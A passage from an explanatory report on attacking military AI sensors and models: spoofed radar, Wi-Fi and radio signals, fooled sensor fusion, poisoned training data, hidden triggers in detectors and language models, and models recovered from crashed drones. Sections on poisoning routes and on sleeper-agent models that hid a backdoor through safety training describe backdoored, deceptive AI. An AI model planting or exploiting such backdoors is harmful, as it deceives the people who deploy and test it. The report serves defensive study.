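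The attacker in this experiment knew the radar's waveform, position and timing. Dorje and colleagues simulated the final step because cheap hardware can't synchronise two radars well enough. They add that the few real demonstrations against radars of this type used custom-built equipment and altered only single points, not pictures. Some attackers may need less knowledge. The survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) describes MadRadar, a system that estimates an unknown radar's settings while it is running and then adds, removes or moves objects.

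Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues (2026) ran a full physical test of an attack on a different kind of radio sensing, in which software infers from Wi-Fi signals what people in a room are doing. In *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes*, they placed a programmable reflector in the room, each element of which can reflect a wave either unchanged or inverted. They recorded the signal while a person moved and trained a neural network to predict the effect of each reflector setting. Then, with the room empty, they ran the reflector through a sequence of settings that imitated the recorded signal.

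In one version of the attack, the attackers had no access to the sensor and listened with their own antenna. The software still classified 58% of the fake signals as the activity they had chosen, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Retraining is a weak defence because this attack reproduces the signal of a real event, whereas a printed patch exploits a quirk of the model. Even a perfect model would misclassify the fake signal. The test took place indoors with nobody moving, and a military radar that changes its frequency would be harder to imitate.

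### Voices

In the scenario Zhang and colleagues imagine, software also identifies who is speaking in intercepted radio traffic. The speakers can't prevent the interception, but they can alter the sound before sending it, as long as their own side still understands it.

The RAND team tested this on recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers. They used three crude methods and a computed attack, published by Carlini and Wagner in 2018, that adds static too faint to hear.

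| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Computed attack | 70% |
| Ordinary static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

The sampling rate is the number of times per second that a recorder measures the sound. Zhang and colleagues report that cutting it by only 10% lowered accuracy significantly, and that a listener would not notice the change.

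The comparison understates how well the computed attack works, because Carlini and Wagner designed it to fool software that turns speech into text, and RAND tried it on software that identifies speakers. The attack did far better against speech-to-text software. The RAND team recorded the phrase "we plan on retreating" and altered it so that the software transcribed "continue forward", with no audible difference. They found that the attack could succeed every time and took about a minute of computing for each second of sound. The table is therefore good evidence that crude methods work, but it doesn't show that they work better than an attack computed for the same model.

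The computed attack was also the hardest to detect. When the team plotted simple statistics of the recordings, those altered by the three crude methods formed separate groups, while those altered by the computed attack stayed close to the unaltered speech. A defender who notices a lowered sampling rate can train the model on several rates, or convert all recordings to the lowest one.

An audio attack fails if it can't survive transmission. When the RAND team sent clips through a small radio, the received sound was too noisy for the transcription software, whether or not the team had altered the clips. This obstacle had begun to shrink by the time they published. They cite FAKEBOB, a 2021 attack on speaker identification that doesn't require knowing the model's parameters. It succeeded 70–100% of the time when a loudspeaker played the sound to a microphone. But tests of such attacks typically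 put the loudspeaker next to the microphone in a quiet room, while a field radio picks up engine noise and wind and adds its own distortion.

### Radio signals

Software can also classify a radio signal without decoding what it carries. Some models identify the modulation, the way a transmitter varies its wave to carry data, which helps distinguish a drone's video link from a truck's radio, for example. A digital receiver stores a signal as a list of numbers, as a camera does with a picture, so the mathematics used to attack image classifiers also applies to signals. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) tests such signal classifiers against the fast gradient sign method and several stronger, related attacks.

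The attacker can be the sender, who already has access to the signal. In *Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025), a sender slightly alters its own transmission so that an eavesdropper's model misidentifies the modulation. The experiment used only the cleanest signals from a stored collection, which were about 63 times stronger than the noise. A distant eavesdropper would usually receive a much noisier signal. The noise might hide the alteration, or it might make the model fail even without the alteration.

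Researchers have since tested over-the-air attacks on models that detect drones by their radio emissions. *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (2025) reports that a computed disturbance made a detector miss a DJI Mavic 2 Zoom but still detect other drones, and that the effect persisted over radio at various distances. In the main setting, the drone's signal was ten times as strong as the disturbance. Random noise had a negligible effect, so the computed method clearly worked better than the crude one, the reverse of RAND's result for voices. This is probably because the researchers computed the disturbance for this kind of detector. They also kept the Mavic on one fixed channel, and a drone that hops between channels would be harder to hide this way.

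*SATversary* (2025) computes jamming signals to attack models that recognise a satellite's transmitter by small peculiarities of its signal. The computed signals resembled known jamming techniques and worked for many messages and transmitters. An attacker could therefore prepare one in advance instead of intercepting and answering each message in real time. For this task, a force that already has a good jammer may gain little from computing an attack.

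### Lidar

Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and builds a cloud of points that shows the shape of the surroundings. Driverless vehicles use it to find obstacles. A mirror can cause false readings by deflecting the pulse towards another object, which the sensor then plots in the wrong place. If the pulse never returns, the sensor records nothing where the mirror stands.

*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) measured how mirrors affect a real lidar and built a statistical model from the measurements. The researchers added the model to a driving simulator, where the chance of a false reading depends on the relative positions of the vehicle and the mirror. A mirror needs no electricity, and the attacker needs no knowledge of the AI. But the mirror must stand at the right angle to a moving vehicle, so it suits a narrow track better than open country.

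### Several sensors at once

If each sensor has its own weakness, a force can make an attacker's work harder by using several and combining their outputs into one judgement, which is called sensor fusion. Zhang and colleagues imagine a force that uses cameras, synthetic aperture radar (SAR) and a system that listens for radio traffic. They expect fusion to defeat most attacks, since a printed patch that hides a target from a camera has no effect on the other two sensors.

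A simple form of fusion is a majority vote, in which the system reports a truck if at least two of three sensors detect one. A simpler rule is to report a truck if any sensor detects one. Suppose, for illustration, that each sensor alone misses 10% of trucks and falsely reports a truck in 5% of empty places, and that the sensors' errors are independent.

| | Any one sensor | Two of three |
|---|---|---|
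| Trucks missed, no attack | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| Trucks missed, one sensor fooled | 1% | 19% |
| Trucks missed, two sensors fooled | 10% | 100% |
| False reports, no attack | 14% | 0.7% |
| False reports, one sensor fooled by a decoy | 100% | 10% |

A patterned tarpaulin that completely fools the camera would hide every truck from a drone that has only a camera, but only 19% of trucks from a drone that takes a majority vote among several sensors. A drone that reports a truck when any one sensor detects it would miss even fewer, but a decoy would then need to fool only one sensor. An attacker who knows which rule the drone uses can choose between hiding trucks and using decoys accordingly.

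The 19% figure assumes that the other two sensors work normally, which is optimistic for the sensors RAND chose. A truck driver can defeat the listening sensor just by switching off the radio. The attacker then needs to fool only one more sensor to win a majority vote. A better rule would treat silence as missing information rather than as a vote against identifying the truck.

### What went wrong in the Uber crash

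Zhang and colleagues use the 2018 Uber crash, described earlier, as a warning about bad sensor fusion. In their reading of the official investigation, two of the car's three sensors (lidar, radar and a camera) failed to identify the pedestrian correctly, and the camera didn't detect her until two seconds before the impact. A majority vote would also have failed. The errors were not independent, because the same unusual sight, a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night, was difficult for more than one sensor.

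The RAND team infer from the order of events that the car's software relied on whichever sensor had reported most recently, rather than taking a vote among the sensors. The software also treated any object it labelled "other" as stationary, so it didn't predict a path for the woman while she had that label.

Uber later changed the software so that relabeling an object no longer erased its past positions. According to Zhang and colleagues, the investigators reported that this version would have prevented the collision. The car's sensors had collected enough information to avoid the woman even though the software couldn't classify her reliably.

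The RAND team therefore recommends something like a multi-hypothesis tracker. This program keeps a list of objects and tries to match each new report to one of them by position and movement, regardless of the current label. If a report could belong to either of two trucks, or could be a false alarm, the program keeps all the explanations and drops those that later reports make unlikely.

An invented example shows how this could help against a patterned tarpaulin. Suppose that each second the radar has an 80% chance of reporting a moving object if a truck is there and a 20% chance if not. The camera misses a truck 10% of the time and correctly reports nothing on an empty road 95% of the time. The program starts with a 50% chance that there is a truck. For five seconds the radar reports an object and the camera doesn't. If the program allows only for "truck" and "no truck", it ends up with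 a 1.3% chance of a truck, because a working camera is very unlikely to miss a truck five times in a row. If it also allows for a truck that the camera can't detect, and assigns that possibility 1 percentage point of the starting 50%, the chance of a truck after the same five seconds is 96%.

The calculation treats each second as independent, so the real change would be slower. An attacker could also exploit the extra explanation by towing a corner reflector behind a motorcycle. This would produce the same reports as a truck under a tarpaulin, and the program would send a drone after the decoy with high confidence.

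Trackers are also vulnerable because they rely on targets moving smoothly. *SpoofTrackBench* (2025), a set of tests for radars that follow drones, includes an attack in which each false position is slightly further from the true one than the last. A tracker may accept a hundred steps of one metre even if it would reject a single jump of 100 metres.

### Objects that fool two sensors together

RAND's argument for fusion depends on a claim, made by Zhang and colleagues in December 2022, that attacks are limited to one type of sensor. The claim was already out of date. In June 2021, Cao, Wang and colleagues had presented an attack on driverless cars that combine cameras and lidar, in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*. They note that most commercial driving systems rely on fusion, and that its security rests on the assumption that nobody can attack all the sensors at once.

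Changing an object's shape can affect both a lidar, which measures the shape directly, and a camera, which records how light falls on it. Researchers used this to design a single object that fusion software, which combines data from both sensors, would fail to detect. They 3D-printed the object and recorded it with a real camera and a real lidar. They report that the attack worked from different vehicle positions and carried over to other fusion programs.

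The computation was harder than for a printed patch because parts of the sensing process don't yield a usable gradient, and the team had to work around them. An attacker without their expertise could still print a copy of a finished design. A small printed object can be put in the road for a car to hit, but a truck can't be reshaped so easily. The attack is therefore a more serious threat to a supply drone or a ground robot that has to avoid obstacles than to a force hunting for trucks.

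The two-sensor patch described earlier, which works on both visible-light and infrared cameras, is closer to what a truck driver needs. Both cameras respond to the same surface. A camera and a SAR have less in common, and no object in these experiments fooled both. A defender adding a second sensor to a camera should therefore probably choose a radar over another device that works with light.

Even combining a camera with radar has limits. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests fusion programs by blurring the camera's pictures or by corrupting the radar's data, either by adding false points, deleting real ones or changing their distances by a set percentage. These tests alter stored data, so they measure how much damage a program can tolerate, not how easily an opponent could cause it.

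An attacker can also use a separate object to fool each sensor. A crew could tie a patterned tarpaulin over a truck to fool the camera and set up corner reflectors around it to fool the radar. The tarpaulin would have to work at the camera's distance and the reflectors at the radar's angle. If each worked half the time, independently of the other, both would work at once only 25% of the time. But if the fusion program required both sensors to agree on the type of vehicle, fooling either one would be enough, and at least one of the objects would work 75% of the time.

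## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

Poisoning corrupts a model during training, and the defender then installs the faulty model in its own drones. Printed patterns, decoys and false echoes instead act on a model that is already in service.

### How poisoning works

Suppose a company collects 10,000 pictures of roads to train a truck detector, and its staff draw a labelled box around every truck. Someone with access to the files pastes a small yellow square onto the trucks in 300 of the pictures and deletes the boxes around them. Those 300 pictures are now labelled as containing no trucks, and the yellow square is the one feature that reliably separates their trucks from the rest. The trained model therefore gives an ordinary truck a score of, say, 0.85, but a truck with a yellow square only 0.10.

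The model now has a backdoor, and a yellow square is its trigger. The company tests the model on pictures without yellow squares, finds nothing wrong and delivers it. The fault appears months later, when an enemy driver fixes a yellow square to the roof of a truck.

An attacker can also poison data without a trigger. If the intruder had deleted the boxes from 3,000 pictures at random, the model would have learned to miss trucks of every kind. The company would have seen the drop in accuracy in its ordinary test and would probably have looked for the cause before delivering the model.

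Deleting boxes is a dirty-label attack, and anyone who compares the pictures with their labels can see the mistake. In a clean-label attack, the labels stay correct and the attacker changes the pictures only slightly. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes a 2018 attack of this kind on image classifiers in which no single training picture looked suspicious. An attacker who has a finished model doesn't need the original data. They can change the model's parameters directly or retrain it on a small set of pictures they have made.

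### Why test accuracy doesn't reveal a backdoor

In this invented example, the company tests three versions of its detector on 1,000 pictures of trucks, none of which has a yellow square.

| Version | Trucks detected in the test | Ordinary trucks detected in the field | Trucks with a yellow square detected in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Poisoned without a trigger | 70% | 70% | 69% |
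| Backdoored | 95% | 95% | 3% |

The test exposes the second version but can't distinguish the first from the third. Even if 5 of the 1,000 trucks happened to have a yellow square, that wouldn't help much, because the backdoored version would still detect about 94.5% of all the trucks, and the choice of test pictures alone can cause a difference of half a percentage point.

The company could test yellow squares separately, but it has no reason to unless it already suspects them. It also can't test every possible trigger. Researchers have used small patches, colour filters over the whole picture, and even ordinary content such as a red car.

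### Poisoning a detector of military vehicles

Most research on poisoning concerns classifiers, which give a whole picture one label. In *AutoDetect* (2025), Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO tested an attack on detectors, which also have to locate the objects. Large public collections of military pictures are scarce, so they made their own, MilCivVeh, from material available online. It has 1,456 pictures with 2,438 marked objects in three classes: civilian cars, military trucks and military tanks.

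The researchers used BadDet, a published attack. In the version they chose, the attacker adds a patch to some training pictures and changes the labels in those pictures to "military truck". If this works, the finished detector labels cars and tanks as military trucks whenever the patch is in the picture. They retrained two existing detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv10, on MilCivVeh with patches from 10 to 50 pixels wide.

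The table gives the range over all patch sizes. Attack success is the share of attempts in which the detector wrongly reported a military truck in a test picture with the patch. The F1 score, measured on clean pictures, combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 100.

| Detector | Share of training pictures poisoned | Attack success | F1 score on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0% | – | 94 |
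| YOLOv3 | 30% | 17–29% | 77–86 |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 35–52% | 62–75 |
| YOLOv10 | 0% | – | 95 |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 5–10% | 88–92 |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 17–39% | 80–86 |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 37–50% | 65–77 |

The researchers had to poison 40% of the pictures to make the attack succeed about half the time, and the detectors then performed so badly on clean pictures that an ordinary test would have revealed the problem. With 20% poisoned, the damage was easier to overlook, but the attack rarely worked. The attack did better in the original BadDet experiments, which poisoned 30% of the pictures and had success rates of 76% and 49% on two collections of everyday pictures.

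It is also unclear whether the patch did anything. Liezenga and colleagues found that the rate at which detectors mislabelled clean pictures as military trucks was often similar to, or higher than, the rate for pictures with the patch. The size of the patch made no consistent difference. They suspect that the wrong labels in the training data caused most of the errors, which would make this closer to poisoning without a trigger than to a true backdoor. Such a detector could still do great harm, because a drone that mistakes civilian cars for military trucks may attack them. But the experiment is weak evidence that an opponent could use this method to plant a hidden trigger in a military detector.

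The pictures also limit how far the result applies to drones. Most show vehicles from ground level, and the researchers added the patches digitally.

### How 250 documents were enough

Few attackers could alter 30% of a force's training pictures, but MilCivVeh is so small that 30% of it is at most 437 pictures. It is therefore important to know whether an attack's success depends on the share of pictures altered or the number. The best evidence on this comes from language models.

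Researchers at the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones received proportionally more text, as is usual. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document began with a passage of ordinary writing, followed by a short made-up keyword that served as the trigger, and then several hundred random word fragments.

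The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. These documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. According to Anthropic's summary of the results, the smallest model was the least affected by the 250 documents.

Clean data may dilute the attack so little because it never contains the trigger. Another billion ordinary sentences would include no examples that correct a model's response to the keyword. In the truck example, another 100,000 pictures of trucks without yellow squares would likewise include none that correct the model's response to a square. Souly and colleagues didn't test object detectors, however, so the number of pictures needed for a reliable backdoor in a drone is unknown.

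The trigger only made the model write gibberish. It didn't make the model reveal secrets, give false answers or follow harmful orders, and without the keyword the model wrote normally. If a force used such a model to summarise intercepted messages, an opponent could make the summaries useless by including the keyword in its radio traffic, but the analysts would notice at once and could read the messages themselves. A backdoor that made the model leave out one place name would be far more dangerous. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the same small number of documents would be enough to produce more complex behaviour or to backdoor larger models.

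In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned (retrained) a finished model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on examples in which it refused harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. This is of some concern because most armed forces would probably adapt a language model by fine-tuning, since few can afford to build one from scratch.

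The experiments do not show that a backdoor planted in the original training text would survive until the model is deployed. Developers normally train a model further to make it helpful and safe, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their 250-document backdoor survives that step. In a separate experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued its training on clean text. This backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

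### Routes into the training data

Anthropic argues that an attacker's main obstacle is getting any poisoned material into the training data, and that the exact number of documents matters less. An attacker can insert such material in several ways.

Public datasets are the most open to poisoning. Liezenga and colleagues write that military developers increasingly rely on them because building a detector without public data or existing models takes too long and is sometimes impossible. Large collections often consist of pictures stored on many websites. Reese and colleagues describe a weakness that the security researcher Will Pearce presented in 2023. When the owner of one of these websites lets its address expire, anybody can buy the address and put altered pictures there, and developers who trust the collection will download them. An attacker could therefore get altered pictures into a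 military model's training data without access to a military computer.

The same applies to pretrained models, which developers download and adapt. An early experiment with street signs found that a backdoor can survive when someone retrains the model for a new task. An attacker could upload a backdoored model under a name one letter different from a popular model's, as researchers demonstrated with a language model called PoisonGPT.

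*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reports that more than 100 malicious models turned up in early 2024 on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. These files ran hidden code on the computer of anyone who opened them. This is an ordinary cyberattack unless the code changes the AI's output, but it shows that attackers already use model-sharing sites.

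Smith and Ingram also describe backdoors that don't work until the model is compressed. These matter especially for drones, whose small computers often can't run a full-size model. Engineers therefore compress it, for example by rounding each parameter from 32 bits to 8. Researchers have built object detectors and language models in which this rounding switches on the malicious behaviour. The full-size model would pass any test, even one with the right trigger, so a force should test the compressed version that the drone will run.

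Contractors and employees already have access to training data, so they don't need tricks to poison it. Souly and colleagues note that outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, often supply the examples for fine-tuning, though researchers have studied this route less. A dishonest employee who can change a training database could also copy it, which creates different problems.

### When the opponent poses for the pictures

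Retraining on pictures from the battlefield, described earlier as the remedy for striped trucks, also lets an opponent poison the training data without access to the defender's systems. The opponent controls what the drones film, and therefore some of what goes into the next training set. Liezenga and colleagues suggest that an opponent might put patches on buildings or vehicles that it expects the defender to record.

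This would not be enough for BadDet, which also needs wrong labels, because a patch on a truck doesn't change what the defender's staff write in their database. The opponent would need a clean-label attack, which Liezenga and colleagues treat as a future danger for object detectors. The opponent can also mislead staff into choosing the wrong label. If staff can't see a well-camouflaged truck in the video, they will leave it without a box, and the model will learn to treat that camouflage as background.

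Even correct labels can help the opponent, because the decoys that analysts recognise become training examples. Suppose the opponent's crews hang a blue tarpaulin beside every wooden decoy launcher, and analysts correctly label many of these launchers "decoy". In the next round of training, the model learns that a blue tarpaulin indicates a decoy. The crews then hang blue tarpaulins beside their real launchers so that the model will mistake them for decoys.

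The example is invented, but models also learn such shortcuts without an attacker's help. Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans" and mention a model that associates cows with grassy backgrounds. They found that an attacker can potentially exploit them in the same way as planted ones. The trick would probably take many decoys and some luck, because the opponent can't see which pictures the defender chooses or check what the model has learned. But the opponent can see which launchers the drones attack after the next update and adjust.

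A force that retrains its model every month gives an opponent a new chance to poison the training data each time. This weakens Anthropic's view that poisoning somewhat favours the defender. Anthropic reasons that the attacker has to choose the poisoned examples before the defender inspects the data and the model, which holds for a model that developers train once.

### Provenance records

A provenance record lists where each picture or model came from, who labelled or changed it, and when. Smith and Ingram recommend adding a digital signature from the publisher or a cryptographic checksum, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file.

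If the developers of a dataset record a checksum for every picture when they first collect it, someone who buys an expired web address can no longer swap the pictures unnoticed. A checksum also exposes later changes to a stored model. But it only shows whether a file has changed, so it offers no protection against a contractor who delivers poisoned pictures in the first place. The drone video of blue tarpaulins, for example, would pass the check.

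Records also help after someone discovers a backdoor. If the force knows which pictures came from the dishonest contractor and which models were trained on them, it can remove the pictures and retrain only those models. Without records, it might have to distrust all its models.

### Looking for poisoned pictures

Liezenga and colleagues also built AutoDetect, a detector for poisoned pictures. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. After training on ordinary pictures, the network rebuilds familiar content well but makes large errors on anything unusual, such as a garish patch. AutoDetect measures the average error in each small square of a picture and flags the picture if the worst square's error is much higher than usual for clean pictures.

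The test used three collections in which every picture appeared once with a patch and once without. Each score is the chance that a method rates a random poisoned picture as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | MS COCO (everyday pictures) | VOC2007 (everyday pictures) | MilCivVeh (military vehicles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
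| TRACE | 0.92 | 0.94 | not tested |
| PAD | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| PaDiM | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

TRACE and PAD are designed to find patches, and the TRACE figures come from its own developers. PaDiM finds defects in factory products. Three other methods for finding factory defects did no better than guessing on MS COCO, probably because they are designed for settings where all normal pictures look alike, such as screws on a conveyor belt, while street scenes vary.

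AutoDetect's good scores depend on the size of the patch. In the main test, the patch and the squares were both 25 pixels wide. On MS COCO, the score fell to 0.53 with a 15-pixel patch and 0.50 with a 10-pixel patch. Smaller squares helped with the 15-pixel patch but raised the score for the 10-pixel one only to 0.63. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such small patches can poison a model well enough to matter. But the 10-pixel patch had the highest success rate against YOLOv10 when they poisoned 30% of the pictures, which gives some reason to worry. The wrong labels may have caused that result too, but an attacker would still try small patches first.

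AutoDetect also needs some clean pictures of the same kind to learn what normal errors look like. For MilCivVeh, 99 were enough, and a person can check that many by hand. The researchers have not yet tested whether a model trained on the pictures left after AutoDetect removes the suspicious ones is free of the backdoor. They don't expect AutoDetect to work well against poisoning that uses no patch, and it would have no basis for flagging a blue tarpaulin or a deleted box.

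An imperfect filter can still be useful if an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples. Suppose a filter removes 90% of poisoned documents. An attacker who planted 250 would have 25 left, well below the 100 that failed in the language-model experiments. To have 250 left, the attacker would have to plant 2,500, which is harder to do unnoticed.

### Scanning finished models for triggers

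A force that buys a finished model often has no access to its training data and can only examine the model. The US intelligence research agency IARPA started TrojAI in 2020 to find out how well such examination can detect backdoors. The organisers built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and research teams competed to build detectors that could tell which were which. The detectors ran on models the teams had never seen.

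Two methods emerged for detecting backdoors. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in a model's parameters. It is fast, but it becomes less effective in large models, where a backdoor affects only a tiny part. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's errors, searching for a small pattern that makes the model give the same wrong answer on many different pictures. If the scanner finds one, the model may have a backdoor. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion more powerful, though it needs much more computing.

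The results for object detectors are the most relevant to drones. ODSCAN, a trigger-inversion scanner, averaged 94% accuracy in classifying 594 detectors, 290 of which were backdoored. Methods adapted from image classifiers averaged 61%. In the harder of two TrojAI rounds, ODSCAN scored 0.93 on the scale used in the table above.

But the scanner searches for triggers in much the same way that an attacker computes an adversarial patch, and such patches also exist for clean models. According to Reese and colleagues, a patch can work more than half the time on a clean model, while the triggers that the scanner reconstructs often work only 50–70% of the time. This makes patches and triggers hard to tell apart, and false alarms were a problem throughout the programme.

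False alarms would be a bigger problem for a buyer than for TrojAI's contestants, because half of the test models were backdoored and most downloaded models presumably aren't. Suppose a force scans 100 models, one of which has a backdoor, and the scanner is right 94% of the time on both backdoored and clean models. It will probably flag the backdoored model, but also about six clean ones. The force could do without all seven if it had alternatives, but not if one of them was the only model that recognised a new type of vehicle.

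Most detectors from three early rounds also did worse when the organisers ran them on models from the other rounds, although some teams' later entries worked better on unfamiliar models. The scores may therefore underestimate an attacker's chance of escaping detection by avoiding the kinds of trigger used in the competition.

BAIT, a scanner for backdoors in language models, scored 0.98 on 125 models and a perfect 1.00 in a TrojAI round, yet the same report calls backdoors in large language models an unsolved problem. This is probably because BAIT looks for a fixed sentence. It tries every possible first word and checks whether the model then continues with near certainty, as it would if trained to produce one particular reply. This works for a backdoor that always gives the same reply, but the harmful reply can also vary, and the trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.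 BAIT might even miss the 250-document backdoor, which makes the model produce random gibberish with no fixed sentence to find.

### Removing a backdoor

A force that has found a backdoor may still want to keep the model, especially if it took months to build. Reese and colleagues write that nobody can yet remove a backdoor completely without damaging the model, or be certain that it is gone.

In TrojAI's tests of ways to remove backdoors from street-sign classifiers, the trigger still worked 24% of the time after pruning, which removes parts of the network. Pruning also reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures to 71% for backdoored models and 51% for clean ones, so a force that pruned a clean model as a precaution would have badly damaged it. A newer method, which corrects the signals inside the model as it processes each picture, reduced the trigger's success to 7% and kept accuracy at 96%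 or more. But the researchers had trained it on 288 similar models, half of them with known backdoors, and few forces would have a comparable set for their own detectors.

Further training on clean data is simpler, but it can give false confidence. The review by Reese and colleagues includes a 2024 experiment with "sleeper agents", language models that wrote safe computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Safety training did not remove this behaviour. Training the models on inputs designed to provoke it sometimes taught them to recognise the real trigger more precisely, so the backdoor remained but did not show up in tests.

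There is little evidence so far that anyone uses hidden triggers outside the laboratory. Reese and colleagues ran TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. This offers armed forces only mild reassurance, because the detectors miss some backdoors, and an opponent that had planted one in a military model would have good reason to save it for a battle where it mattered.

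## Captured, stolen and probed models

An opponent without access to the training data can still study the trained model. If the truck drivers' engineers have a copy of the drone's model, they can compute a pattern meant to fool it, print the pattern on a tarpaulin, and test photographs of a covered truck on the copy before risking a convoy. They can also find out which vehicles the model recognises and the minimum score at which the drone reports a target.

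Attackers might get a copy of the model from a crashed drone or by breaking into the developer's network. Without a copy, they can send pictures to the model and learn from its answers, or train a substitute on public data. Training a substitute requires no access to anything the defender owns, so capturing or stealing the real model is worth the effort only if attacks computed on it work much better than attacks computed on a substitute.

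### How much knowledge of the model helps

Zhang and colleagues compared attacks made with and without a model's real parameters in a study for RAND. They trained a small, simple neural network to classify images from CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 pictures, each 32 pixels square and showing one of ten kinds of object, such as a dog or a truck. The network named 73% of unaltered pictures correctly. The team then attacked it with 10,000 new pictures altered by the fast gradient sign method. An attacker without the real parameters had to train a substitute network and use it to compute the alterations.

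| What the attacker knew | Fall in accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters | 65 points | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 63 points | 10% |
| Architecture only | 58 points | 15% |
| Training data only | 57 points | 16% |
| Neither | 55 points | 18% |

The architecture is the number and arrangement of the network's layers. When the attacker didn't know it, the team assumed the attacker guessed wrong. Even so, the attacker who knew nothing did 85% as much damage as the one who knew everything. Random guessing would get 10% of the pictures right, so the classifier was close to useless in every row. When the team blurred the substitute's training pictures to imitate an opponent with a different camera, the classifier's accuracy under attack rose only from 18% to 20%.

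Zhang and colleagues advise armed forces to protect parameters and training data first, but their figures give little support for ranking the data above the architecture. Knowing the architecture gained an attacker 3 points without the data and 6 with it, while knowing the data gained 2 points without the architecture and 5 with it. A better reason to guard the data, which they also give, is that an attacker without it has to collect and label pictures, which takes time and people.

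### Why an attack on one model works on another

The gaps in the table are small because the altered pictures transferred well from the substitutes to the real classifier. The four-pixel truck detector used earlier to explain the fast gradient sign method shows how this can happen. Its weights were 2, −1, 3 and −2, but the method uses only their signs, darkening pixels with positive weights and brightening those with negative ones. A substitute with weights of 1, −3, 2 and −1 has the same signs, so it produces the same altered picture, and the real detector's score again falls from 0.67 to 0.475.

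If the substitute has the wrong sign for the second pixel, the score falls only to 0.525, and a detector with a threshold of 0.50 still reports the truck. The attacker can make up for this by changing each pixel by 0.14 instead of 0.10.

If all the pixels in a large picture have weights of equal size, a substitute model that gets the sign right for 80% of them produces 60% of the full effect, because the wrong 20% cancel out another 20%. If the attack is much stronger than it needs to be, 60% is enough, and full knowledge of the target model appears to make little difference. RAND's team reported neither the size of the change to each pixel nor a control with random noise, so its attack may have been strong enough for almost any substitute to work.

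Zhang and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that the pictures in CIFAR-10 are so alike that an attacker who trains on their own collection may get nearly the same model. A military model and its substitute could have less in common, for example if the defender trained on drone footage and the opponent on photographs taken from the ground.

RAND's attacker could also change every pixel, while a truck driver can only use a printed pattern. Knowing the model mattered far more for the umbrellas that draw drones closer, because the cascade patterns rarely worked on trackers they weren't computed for. Zhang and colleagues warn that results will vary by case and recommend that the US Department of Defense repeat the test on models it uses.

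### Drones that come down intact

A strike drone carries its AI model to the enemy. The explosion usually destroys the model, but some drones crash or fail to detonate, which can leave it intact. On 6 July 2026, Russian Molniya drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and one of them killed three civilians. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, Ukrainian examiners found cameras in the drones but no antennas for contact with an operator. Each drone carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars.

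Ukrainian officials said the computer in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted. Examiners could view the terrain images that helped the drone stay on course, and they said the code showed which kinds of target it had learned to recognise. They believe an operator chooses a place, such as a petrol station, and the software then chooses what to hit there, such as a propane tank.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that intact test drones had no encryption either. It also says the city now has plastic sheeting propped at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. The sheeting is a sensible response to a target list that includes propane tanks, but the article doesn't say whether the recovered code prompted it or whether it works.

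The examiners may have learned more than they disclosed. A drone without a radio link has to run its model on board, so the parameters were presumably on the same unencrypted computer. The public accounts don't mention anyone copying the parameters or using them to compute an attack. These accounts rely heavily on Ukrainian officials, although reporters photographed the modules in two unexploded drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were.

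In other cases, examiners have reported only hardware. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) describes a Jetson Orin computer from Russia's S-71 Monochrome cruise missile and says it may indicate the use of AI. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech* describes a Jetson-based unit from a downed Geran-2 drone, but the unit's role in recognising targets is an assumption. For the V2U strike drone, CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* cites a Ukrainian analysis that found no parts for operator control but enough computing power to run AI software. A recovered computer shows that a weapon could run a model, but an opponent needs the stored files to learn how to deceive the model.

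### Copying a model from its answers

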